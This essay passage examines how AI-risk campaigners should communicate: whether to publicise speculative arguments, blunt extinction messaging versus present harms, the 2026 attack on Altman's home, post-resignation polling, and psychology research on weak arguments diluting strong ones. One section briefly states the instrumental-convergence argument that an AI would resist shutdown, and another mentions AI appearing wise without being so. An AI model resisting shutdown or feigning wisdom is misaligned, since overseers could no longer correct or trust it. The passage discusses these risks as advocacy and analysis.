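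AI safety research seems to have moved away from theory. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Part of the fall reflects rapid growth in research on chatbots, and the early percentages may rest on very few papers. The figures fit Dai's claim of neglect, but they don't show whether the subject is underrated or researchers gave it up because it wasn't productive.

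Dai's case would be stronger with an example of a problem that once seemed obscure and later proved important, and alignment is the obvious candidate. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a series of posts about 12 years of arguing over AI risk, David Krueger recalls that most AI researchers once dismissed alignment as a non-issue. Within a few years of 2020 the whole field accepted it as a core technical problem, although many still denied that it threatened human survival. But Krueger credits this change to large language models, whose makers needed alignment methods to get useful work out of them. If progress in AI makes problems obvious anyway, explaining them early is less urgent. Early work could still give researchers a head start, and some problems may become obvious only when it is too late to fix them.

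Another objection is that most of the philosophical problems can wait. If people first build a corrigible AI, they can study ethics and decision theory afterwards, perhaps with its help, and correct the AI as they learn. Dai doubts that this would be safe. An AI that reasons badly about philosophy might lead people into catastrophic errors, and it is easier to make an AI appear wise than to make it wise. Someone would also have to decide when and how to correct the AI. Dai would prefer to stop AI development until people understand these problems better, and explaining them partly helps build support for that. The objection is still strong for questions about other universes, which probably won't need an answer before the first corrigible AI exists.

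Finally, the examples may put people off. Dai deliberately left them out of the first post, reasoning that most readers would find a real but illegible problem confusing or unreal and would end up arguing about the example. One reader thought the post was no better without them, and summed up its likely effect as "Navel-gazers think it's essential to navel-gaze." Another said that if the post would be dismissed either way, it was better to give examples. Dai's later list gave critics specific problems to assess, and one critic sorted these into problems that were already compelling and "super-esoteric" ones that could wait.

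### Answering the next question

Defending the simple case may also require difficult arguments. Someone who agrees that building a machine far smarter than people sounds unsafe will often ask why this would happen in their lifetime, how software could hurt anybody, or why engineers couldn't just switch it off. Some people in the field think that good answers to these questions are usually less intuitive than the simple case.

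For example, the short answer to why we couldn't just switch the system off is instrumental convergence. Being switched off would get in the way of almost any goal, so the system would have a reason to resist it. A persistent questioner will then ask why the system would have goals of that kind, and answering soon involves the disputes about goal-directedness that Grace described.

Advocates of restraint rightly emphasise that every added step gives people one more thing to doubt. But someone who raises an objection already has the doubt, and refusing to answer does nothing to remove it. It is sensible for campaigners to leave these answers out of the opening pitch and have them ready for anyone who asks. Progress in AI has made some of the answers shorter, since a person who has watched an AI agent finish a long project needs less persuading that machines can pursue goals.

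A shallow understanding of the simple case can also lead people to do unhelpful things. A person who remembers only that superintelligence would be immensely powerful may decide that the right people should build it first. This may partly explain why Bostrom's *Superintelligence* inspired OpenAI, even though much of the book is about how hard such a machine would be to control.

The common objections are about timing, capability and control, and acausal trade doesn't help answer any of them. This argument therefore supports publicising the harder parts of alignment, but not everything that specialists write.

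### What drew researchers in

Supporters of publication also say that difficult ideas attract the people who later do the work. The best available evidence is an Open Philanthropy survey, conducted in late 2020, of 217 people, most of them doing or interested in work meant to improve the long-term future. Rose reported in *Introduction & Takeaways* that respondents rated the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky among their top influences, on a par with whole organisations. Books, blog posts and other content received 20 to 30% of the credit shared among the 34 organisations, groups and works in the survey, but about 15% on another measure that also counted conversations with particular people.

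The survey is seriously limited as evidence here because Open Philanthropy invited people whose careers it thought promising, so anyone the same writings had driven away was unlikely to be included. Even among those who stayed, sources connected with the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and LessWrong, drew negative responses more often than other sources. Yudkowsky's works may therefore have attracted some excellent researchers while repelling a larger number of people the survey missed.

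Open Philanthropy also found that respondents most often first encountered effective altruism and related ideas through personal contact, and that more had started with a class at school or university than with Bostrom's work. Several had started with Wait But Why, a popular blog that retold Bostrom's ideas in plain language. Bostrom's high overall rating therefore seems to come more from people who were already interested than from people who discovered the subject through him. This is consistent with offering a simple introduction first and harder reading afterwards.

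The individual stories are only anecdotal evidence. *How to Become an AI Safety Researcher* draws on interviews with 11 people, three of whom said that *Superintelligence* had been especially important in their decision to work on AI safety. One of the three, Alex Turner, read it during a PhD in AI and changed both his research topic and his supervisor. Wentworth was working as a data scientist when he became absorbed in the nature of agency, at first for reasons unrelated to AI. He left his job in 2018 and found that a series of essays on agents closely resembled his own research. The interviewees were not a random sample, and they too had all stayed in the field.

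Krueger's experience suggests the opposite. He was surprised that so few people in AI took up safety out of intellectual curiosity, since it offered the kind of deep problem scientists usually love. Most who came later did so because alignment had become useful. From about 2021, a growing number, including established professors, were frightened by how well the new models worked.

Direct conversation may do more than waiting for curious people to find an essay. In *Predicting Research Interest in AI Alignment*, 82 of 86 AI researchers answered a follow-up message after interviews about the arguments for AI risk. Of these, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. The study had no comparison group, and the interviews covered the general arguments for risk, so the results are weak evidence about the most exotic ones.

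This suggests that demanding books and essays brought some able people into the field. It doesn't show that they brought in more than they drove away, or that writing about acausal trade would have attracted as many as *Superintelligence*, which is mostly a long, careful case for worrying about AI.

### Different messages for different people

Dai's original argument is mainly about the leaders and policymakers who decide whether to release an AI, and the researchers and funders who neglect the problems those leaders can't see. A campaign can give the public the simple case while specialists explain corrupting power to a minister's advisers. The two efforts conflict only if the specialists' arguments reach the public and damage the campaign.

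Dai sometimes wants a wider audience. Dai's list of people who need to understand these problems includes the general public, and in the comments Dai counts voters among the key decision-makers. Dai also admits that the main weakness of this work so far has been its limited reach beyond LessWrong, and would like somebody with better communication skills to take it up. That person would need to find more explanations like the one about the shopkeeper, because an essay doesn't make a problem legible if its readers are still puzzled, however many people see it.

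## Two rival simple messages: extinction stated plainly, or present harms first

A campaigner who leaves out every speculative argument still has to choose what to say. Some people in AI safety want to tell the public plainly that superintelligence could kill everyone. Others would start with harms people already notice, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children, and bring in the larger danger later. Most people on both sides accept the simple case. They disagree about what the public will listen to, and about whether it is honest to lead with something other than their main worry.

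### The case for candour

Nate Soares argues for plain speech in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who mentions extinction as if it were shameful teaches others to treat it as shameful. By courage he means saying what you believe the real problem is. You can do this politely and tell a senator he is free to disagree.

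Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, gives four reasons not to replace extinction with a milder subject. First, people are good at spotting dishonesty. If you think AI-assisted terrorism is a secondary issue, your arguments about it won't quite make sense, and listeners will decide that you are either confused or hiding something. Second, it is unnecessary, because frank conversations about superintelligence go better than evasive ones. Third, it leads to the wrong policies, since measures against deepfakes do nothing to stop a race to superintelligence. Fourth, there may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the unfamiliar one.

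The argument about policy is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on how people react to a message. A government could ban every deepfake without slowing the AI race. The argument about dishonesty applies only to speakers who think their chosen subject is secondary, and many people who campaign about jobs care most about jobs. The shortage of time could favour either message, because if superintelligence is close, campaigners may need whichever one gets a law passed soonest. Whether frank talk is better received is an empirical question, and Soares and Yudkowsky admit that they have no expertise in politics.

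Soares, the leading advocate of blunt speech, also wants speculative arguments kept out of the message to the public. In the comments on his post, he complained that LessWrong users get lost in arguments such as whether AI might turn out fine because we are all in a simulation, or whether the chance of disaster is 25% or more than 90%. They then fail to tell people that companies are building superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

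### Dinners and endorsements

Soares's favourite story is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest suggested that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he feared AI systems would improve themselves until they wiped humanity out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

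Soares says he has had many encouraging talks in Washington, but he can't share most of the details. An official who goes to dinner with people worried about AI is probably more interested in the subject than most of his colleagues. One LessWrong critic also thought the story showed only which beliefs go over well, not how boldly to state them.

The early praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is better evidence, and Soares describes how he and Yudkowsky collected it. They sent unsolicited emails to famous people and got few replies. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some officials praised the book in private. People with a slight connection to the two, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, responded much more warmly. Soares doesn't recall any of these approaches failing, but the table meant to track them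 "quickly devolved into chaos".

Soares thinks they approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said there wasn't time. Here, at least, he reports the refusals as well as the successes. But the sample is so small that, even if the two authors had picked it at random from the whole profession, the result would be compatible with a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

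People can praise a book without agreeing with its title. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, was sceptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Bernanke called the book a compelling account of risks that AI "could pose". These people were willing to put their names on a very blunt book, which is more than many advocates expected. But nobody asked them to endorse a milder book for comparison, so their praise can't show that bluntness works better. They had also been given a whole book of argument, while most of the public will only hear the title.

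### What killed SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it before passing it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. One drafter, a friend of his, took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law.

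Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz had said that such regulation would set America back in its race with China, and J.D. Vance had said that it would protect established companies from new competitors. Soares thought both men saw it as regulation of an ordinary industry because nobody had told them clearly that survival was at stake. He also thought the modest remedy looked suspicious, since drafters who really believed that everyone might die would ask for more than annual reports.

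An innocent answer is that people facing a large danger often ask for a small first step because they think they can get it. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views, so it can't be used to decide between them. His friend later said that the endorsements for the book were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would accept. A footnote in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* includes the friend's caveat that courage working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

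A critic on LessWrong asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that, as far as he remembers, he had expected a franker bill to be less likely to pass. He had wanted one anyway because it would do more good if it passed and improve the public conversation even if it failed. He thinks the actual bill did harm by implying both that annual reports could deal with the danger and that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously.

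The friend therefore judged the bill by whether it became law, while Soares judged it mostly by what people learned from it. The critic thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, and so saw its failure as a loss. Soares thought passing it would have achieved little. How much to compromise on wording depends largely on how much the compromise would have achieved, and we can't learn that from studies of messages.

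### Other doubts about bluntness

Soares had advised people to share their concerns as if they were obvious and sensible. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that speakers shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when their audience doesn't. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and they lose the chance to say "actually that's not obvious". Shlegeris prefers to state his concerns plainly while indicating which ones he expects people to doubt. For example, he presents "AI is a huge deal" as easier to accept than the idea that AI might want to take our things. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners believe. He said he had mainly been thinking of people who give wobbly answers because they are caught up in LessWrong's disputes about the odds, when they could simply say that the whole situation is reckless. He also said they shouldn't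 present a widely shared worry as a fringe view.

Another commenter worried about sounding like someone who demands attention for a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, an appeal people hear often and have learned to ignore. Soares agreed that the appeal does damage, but blamed it on timidity. He thought people who believe the danger is large should say so instead of retreating to the claim that even a small chance would matter. He went too far in adding that almost nobody who has studied the subject thinks the chance is really small, since other commenters pointed to informed sceptics who put it at around 1%.

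A third objection came from a commenter closer to the 25% end, who thought a campaign to stop AI could make many possible futures worse. The commenter therefore couldn't honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without describing what kind of stop they wanted. They compared such a statement to Iranian leftists saying that the Shah's regime had to end, which was right in a sense, but a great deal depended on how it ended. It is therefore easier to justify speaking plainly about the danger than about the remedy.

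### The psychological case for present harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend starting with jobs and children. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, but think that telling people so is a poor way to get them to act. They want to raise salience, meaning how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, as distinct from what they believe about it. They argue that officials and lobbyists mostly decide the outcome when salience is low.

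Their argument draws on three findings from general psychology. One is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond by defending their self-esteem and their existing worldview. The paper infers that a slogan like "everyone dies" will catch people's attention, but that most will then dismiss it.

This inference is weak. If reminders of death make people cling to their existing outlook, such reminders could make someone who already distrusts AI companies more hostile to AI. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey of five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. The paper's main example of a story that engaged the public is also about death. Searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, after news reports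 about teenagers who had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues also list *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the works that successfully mobilised the public. They explain this awkward example in a footnote, saying that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may explain why nuclear war felt real to viewers, but it doesn't explain why so much death didn't put them off.

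The second finding is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and most people guess far less. Experiments have found this bias even among highly educated people who know about it. The paper argues that the public will therefore find scenarios of very fast AI progress unrealistic. This is a good reason not to base a pitch on a growth curve, but the simple case doesn't need one, because it concerns what happens if AI becomes much more capable than people, whether that takes three years or thirty. The bias does make urgency harder to convey, but that would also be true for a campaign warning that AI will soon take most jobs.

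The third is the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this from remembering a message to engaging with it, which is a larger claim. It is still the most plausible of the three, because a parent can easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, while nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover. But speakers can make extinction personal too. Soares, for example, recommends saying, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death."

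None of this research was about AI. The paper's more direct evidence is that warnings of extinction had been prominent for three years without creating a mass movement, and that few people searched the web for "AI extinction". The search figures are weak evidence, because people can fear extinction from AI without searching for that phrase. The paper also reports a test of messages in which extinction was the weakest of six themes, and this test supports the paper's advice better than the psychology does.

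### Allies and what they would want

Another argument for putting present harms first is about power. Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence through persuasion alone. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that supports the industry, claims to have raised $140 million. McCoy thinks the movement needs allies with power of their own, such as workers, parents and people who live near data centres. He calls their complaints "symptoms" of a larger problem, which is that unaccountable investors and executives are gathering enormous power.

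John Sherman, the president of the AI Risk Network, says extinction is his main concern but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." Transformer describes the kind of family he has in mind. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, one child spends hours on ChatGPT, and another wants to leave college for a construction job. Sherman would start with any of these worries. Yet he joined the cause himself after reading an article in which Yudkowsky said he expected every human to die. Blunt messages may persuade unusual people, who then conclude, perhaps rightly, that the same messages won't persuade everyone else.

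Anton Leicht worries about a coalition this broad because he expects it to drop extinction when the bargaining starts. He thinks the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Demands that draw crowds, such as a moratorium on data centres, aren't necessarily good policy.

The campaign against data centres illustrates both positions. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the monitoring group Data Center Watch cited in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). No march about superintelligence has cost AI companies anything like that. But many residents object to higher electricity bills, and a company can answer that complaint by paying for its own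 power supply, then go on training the same AI. McCoy's diagnosis has a similar gap, because a government could take superintelligence away from billionaires and build it itself without anyone being better able to control it.

McCoy replies that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case, and that the groups that organise will shape them. If people worried about extinction stay out of politics, he says, their community's "concerns will be left out". Leicht's worry matters most for a demand that no ally needs, such as an international ban on superintelligence, and least for one that serves several groups. For example, parents and people who fear extinction could both support making AI companies meet independent safety standards. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 86% of Americans favoured this even if it slowed development.

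### When an emphasis misleads

Every short message leaves something out, so an omission can't be dishonest in itself. It becomes misleading when it gives listeners a false belief about something that affects their decision, such as why the speaker wants a law or what would satisfy the speaker.

Whether a sentence passes this test depends on who says it. A union organiser who warns that AI will take people's jobs is telling her audience what worries her. A researcher who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone, but gives the same warning to win support for limits on AI, is letting his audience misunderstand his reasons. Soares similarly objects when someone whose pressing worry is superintelligence says "we can all agree" that AI shouldn't help terrorists make bioweapons. He would presumably not object if a biosecurity expert said it.

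Sherman's "side roads" are harder to judge. He tells reporters openly that extinction is his main concern, but a family that met him at a meeting about school chatbots might not know that. He could tell them in one sentence that he cares about the chatbots and is even more worried about where the technology is heading. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise publish their plan to use everyday concerns to build demand for broader measures against AI risk. Campaigners who follow such a plan could ask themselves whether they would be comfortable with their own supporters reading it, and they probably would be if they also sincerely want to protect children.

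Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% would mislead the public by repeating "everyone dies". One reader who disagreed with Soares on many points still endorsed a milder form of his advice, which was to work out which position you do have the courage to defend and then state it without embarrassment. For many people, that position might be that the danger is real and society should do more about it.

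By this standard, a campaigner who worries because of the simple case misleads nobody by leaving out acausal trade. But a researcher who mainly feared that companies would create suffering machines would mislead the public about what she wanted and why if she gave them only the simple case.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's chat forum over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

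Extinction messages may have contributed, because a person who is certain that a company is about to kill everyone might decide that burning down its headquarters is the lesser evil. This danger comes mainly from the most confident version of the message, since someone who thinks catastrophe is only possible has much less reason to think that violence would save lives.

Transformer puts more weight on the lack of a political outlet. It suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a movement that could turn fear and anger into political action. The article draws a comparison with climate activists, who have warned the public for decades that climate change threatens civilisation. There has been less violence than one would expect if such warnings reliably produced attackers, perhaps because organised politics gave people a better way to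 respond.

The suspect's history doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since he had found PauseAI, a lawful campaign group, and spent time in its forum. The group may have been too small to make him feel that politics could work, but that is speculation. We can't tell from a single attack how much either cause contributed.

Messages about present grievances can also lead to violence. Many people who cheered the attack online seemed to be motivated by hatred of rich executives. Transformer compares them to the admirers of Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of a health insurance company in 2024. That case had nothing to do with human extinction. Sherman, who wants the broadest possible coalition, once said on a podcast that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. The Center for AI Safety parted with him after clips of his remarks surfaced,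 a little over two weeks after hiring him. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the companies down. Campaigners can avoid such language whichever subject they choose.

### The surge of September 2026

Five months later, a blunt message about extinction reached far more people than any before it. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting their fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade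 at more than 10%.

Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with posts about two similar resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million in its first two days. Politicians also responded quickly. Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", though his earlier remarks about China had shown Soares that the message wasn't getting through.

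Candour alone may not explain this success, because others had been candid before. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most eminent scientists, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference. By September 2026 a large majority of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, so Coxon was addressing people who already disliked the industry. There may also have been an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Chance events, such as who shares a post first, can start a cascade, and cascades spread true claims as easily as false ones.

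If resentment about electricity bills prepared people to hear about extinction, the surge supports McCoy and Sherman as well as Soares. LessWrong's strangest speculative essays had been online for years, but they didn't stop a simple warning from reaching an enormous audience. The response might have been larger without them.

Polls taken afterwards found widespread concern. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half believed AI leaders who gave such warnings were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Later that month, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could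 threaten human survival.

It is much harder to say how far the surge raised these numbers, because the earlier polls used different questions. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% chose one of the two most worried answers. In March 2026, 41% told YouGov they were concerned that some technology would do so. "Concerned" can mean that a person thinks extinction is likely, or only that it would be terrible. In May and June 2026, pollsters avoided that ambiguity by asking 3,008 registered voters about likelihood, and 27% said that AI would probably drive humanity extinct.

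Quinnipiac University Poll asked one question both before and after Coxon's post, and the answers barely changed. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and in September 53% did. The question is about daily life, so it could easily miss a change in people's fear of extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. A change over three years can't be attributed to one week in September, but it suggests that fear of extinction, which liberals and conservatives shared about equally in 2023, is becoming partisan.

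The surge may have changed how high people rank the danger more than whether they believe in it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 6% of voters surveyed in May and June named AI as one of their top two issues. Even among those who thought extinction likely, fewer than one in ten did. A later poll that repeated the question would show whether 100 million views had made people rank the danger higher.

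What people want done about the danger is also unclear. In the *Politico* poll, 48% said that AI was good enough already and that companies should pause development, while 31% wanted them to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who would choose a pause over continuing seem to want something milder. Coxon's post offered them little guidance. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, complained that he had left the public anxious without telling them what to do.

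## Whether a weaker argument drags down a stronger one

Advocates of restraint assume that adding a weak argument to a strong one weakens the case. The opposite view, that two reasons are better than one, sounds just as plausible. Psychologists have tested both for decades, mostly with arguments about university exams, swimming pools and giving up smoking.

### Adding and averaging

Suppose we score each argument by how far it favours a conclusion, with 0 for no effect. The simple case scores 8 with some listener, and a weaker argument scores 3. If the listener adds the arguments together, the result is

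8 + 3 = 11

and the weaker argument helps, as would any argument that scores above zero.

If the listener averages, their starting opinion counts too. Say they begin neutral, at 0, and give everything equal weight. The strong argument alone produces

(0 + 8) / 2 = 4

and the two together produce

(0 + 8 + 3) / 3 ≈ 3.7

so the weaker argument does a little harm. More generally, if the listener's present view A is the average of m numbers, a new argument of strength x changes it to

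(mA + x) / (m + 1) = A + (x − A) / (m + 1)

which is lower than A only when x is lower than A. The new argument therefore has to beat the current average, which here is 4, and needn't come close to the strong argument's 8. An argument of 5 would raise the result to 4.3.

As the case improves, a new argument has to be stronger to help. Two arguments of 8 bring a neutral listener to 5.3, and the argument of 5 would then pull them down very slightly. If people average, a weak argument also does most harm among those who already agree. A sceptic at −4 moves to 2 after the strong argument and to 2.3 after the argument of 3, while a sympathiser at 6 moves to 7 and then drops to 5.7.

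Support can also fall if listeners add up the scores of arguments, but only if they count the new argument as a reason against the conclusion and score it below zero. An argument scored at −2 would bring a total of 8 down to 6. Either model could therefore explain an experiment in which a terrible argument reduces support. To find out which model is right, researchers need an argument that raises support slightly when presented alone but lowers it when presented with a stronger one.

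### Dilution

James Shanteau tested this in 1975 using beads. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and another held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each back, and after every two beads people estimated the chance that they came from the mostly white box. After two white beads the average estimate was 69.3%, while the correct answer was about 84%. The next pair was one white and one red, which is equally likely from either box and so should not have changed the estimate. But the average fell to 64.0%, and then to 60.6% after another such pair.

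People who added up the evidence would have ignored the mixed pairs. Averaging explains why the estimates fell, because a mixed pair by itself suggests a 50% chance, which pulls the average towards the middle.

Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley reported the same thing in 1981 for predictions about people, and called it the dilution effect. Someone who hears that a student studies very long hours may predict excellent grades, then become less confident on learning that the student also plays tennis. Psychologists still disagree about why. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the extra details make the person seem a less typical member of a group. If so, a useless detail that fits the stereotype should strengthen the prediction. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* challenges the usual assumption that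 people combine the evidence badly.

### Counting arguments and weighing them

An argument isn't quite like a bead, because people can ignore it. In 1984 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for comprehensive exams at their university. Some students believed the exams would begin the next year, and others believed they were ten years away. One of the strong arguments was that a national board would give the university its highest rating. One of the weak ones, which *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) calls "specious", compared making only graduate students take such exams to racial discrimination.

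The students read either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. According to Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!*, students with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when all were weak. Those with more at stake found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments less persuasive than three weak ones.

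The usual explanation is that people who don't care much about a subject take a long list of arguments as a sign of a good case, while people who do care examine the arguments themselves. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) provides some conflicting evidence. It varied the number of arguments and how likable the speaker was. People who expected to discuss the subject later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. The other participants were swayed by the speaker's likability but not by the number of arguments. Inattentive people seem to use a shortcut, but they don't always count arguments.

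Neither experiment mixed strong arguments with weak ones, but Friedrich et al. (1996) did in *Argument Integration and Attitude-Change*. They noted that the few earlier studies of the question had given conflicting results. Again using university exams, they varied the number of strong arguments, the number of weak ones and the students' involvement, and found clear evidence that weak arguments reduced the change in students' attitudes.

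In this research, a message is "weak" if people who think about it have mostly unfavourable thoughts, a definition that *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) attributes to Petty and Cacioppo. This definition doesn't depend on logic, so a carefully reasoned essay on acausal trade could count as weak and a popular fallacy as strong. Because weak messages are defined by unfavourable reactions, the weak arguments in these experiments probably had negative persuasive value, in which case simply adding the arguments' values together would explain the harm.

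Friedrich and Smith (1998), in *Suppressive Influence of Weak Arguments in Mixed-Quality Messages*, found evidence in two experiments that weak arguments can make a message less persuasive even when it also contains strong ones. Weak arguments by themselves made people reject positions they had previously held. The order of the weak and strong arguments didn't affect how people rated their quality. The weak arguments seemed to reduce support separately, without making the strong ones look any worse.

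A stranger who listens politely to the campaigner for two minutes is probably not very involved, so one extra argument may do little harm. A stranger who then looks up the organisation is more involved than most people and will examine what they find more critically.

### How weak is too weak

Most campaigners are more likely to include a fairly good argument, because it seems to do no harm, than one they know is terrible. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) argues that this is a common mistake, because people add up the value of the parts when they put a package together but average it when they judge one.

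In their first study, Weaver and colleagues asked some people to imagine selling an iPod with a cover and choose whether to include a free song. Eleven out of 12 included it. Other people said how much they would pay for one of the two packages. The average was $242 without the song and $177 with it.

It is hard to believe that a free song makes an iPod worth $65 less. Only 42 people gave prices, and those prices varied so much that the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about $5 to more than $120. Six further studies also supported the paradox, but research of this kind warrants caution. When a large project repeated findings from 164 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018, about half of the papers held up.

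Products may also differ from arguments. A shopper could take a cheap extra as a sign of a cheap product, but the smell of cigarettes in a car has no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer. The 2014 study, *“Top 10” reasons*, therefore tested real public information campaigns. Weaver, Hock and Garcia showed 34 smokers either ten reasons to quit from the US National Institutes of Health or just the two strongest. Smokers who saw two reasons rated their inclination to quit at an average of 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.90 for those who saw ten. Of another 34 people asked to choose a campaign, 88% chose the longer list.

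Two more studies tested lists of reasons, one for voting and one for exercising. Among 107 students, the three strongest reasons to vote produced a stronger intention to vote than the full ten (6.25 against 5.54). In the exercise study, the short list did better only among students who enjoy thinking hard. Among the others, the long list did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. This fits the idea that attentive people weigh arguments, but the evidence comes from 54 students.

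*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports the most useful experiments for a campaigner, because they varied how weak the weak arguments were. In the first experiment, 153 people read about a fictional politician who wanted to renovate a cultural centre. The strong argument was that new heating and insulation would reduce pollution. The weak ones were an extra window, softer lighting in the foyer and new terrace tiles. Support was highest among people who read all four arguments, so the weak ones seemed to add to the effect of the strong one.

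The second experiment, with 172 people, was about a railway. The strong argument was that the journey would take 30 minutes less, and the weak ones were that the ride would be quieter, with fewer curves and less vibration. This time the weak arguments reduced support, from 3.75 to 3.47 on a five-point scale. The researchers suspected that the weak arguments about the cultural centre had been too good, because people had rated them closer to the strong argument than they rated the weak railway arguments.

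This explanation came after the results, but *The paradox of argument strength* reports two further experiments that tested it. One used four very weak arguments for renovating a swimming pool, such as removing scratches from the tiles, and they again reduced support, from 4.32 to 4.04. The other advertised a medical check-up to young adults, using arguments that students had rated beforehand on a five-point scale:

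| Arguments shown | Students' ratings of the added arguments | Support for the check-up |
|---|---|---|
| Strong argument only (early detection of disease) | none added | 3.56 |
| Strong plus three weak (such as a free video on cholesterol) | 1.45 to 1.82 | 3.11 |
| Strong plus three moderate (such as advice on diet) | 3.16 to 3.47 | 4.07 |

Moderate arguments helped, and very weak ones hurt. The paper treats these as two different patterns, adding and averaging, but averaging alone could produce both. A moderate argument would help if it were above the listener's current average, and a free video would hurt if it were below it. The experiments can't show whether averaging explains both results, because people rated the arguments and the check-up on different scales and each group had only 36 to 45 people.

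The weak arguments in these four experiments were so trivial that a reader might wonder why anyone mentioned them. Acausal trade is strange rather than trivial, and its effect on a reader might be worse than that of a free video, or just different.

### Judging drafts side by side

People may also average the information in a package when they judge it by itself, but add it up when they see the package next to another. *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* (Weaver and Garcia) found this pattern in four studies. For example, a job at a small credit union may weaken a CV that also lists Goldman Sachs, but employers who compare the CV with and without that job prefer the longer version. *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited* (Krüger et al., 2014) reported a similar difference in three experiments and suggested that comparison draws people's attention to whatever only one package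 has.

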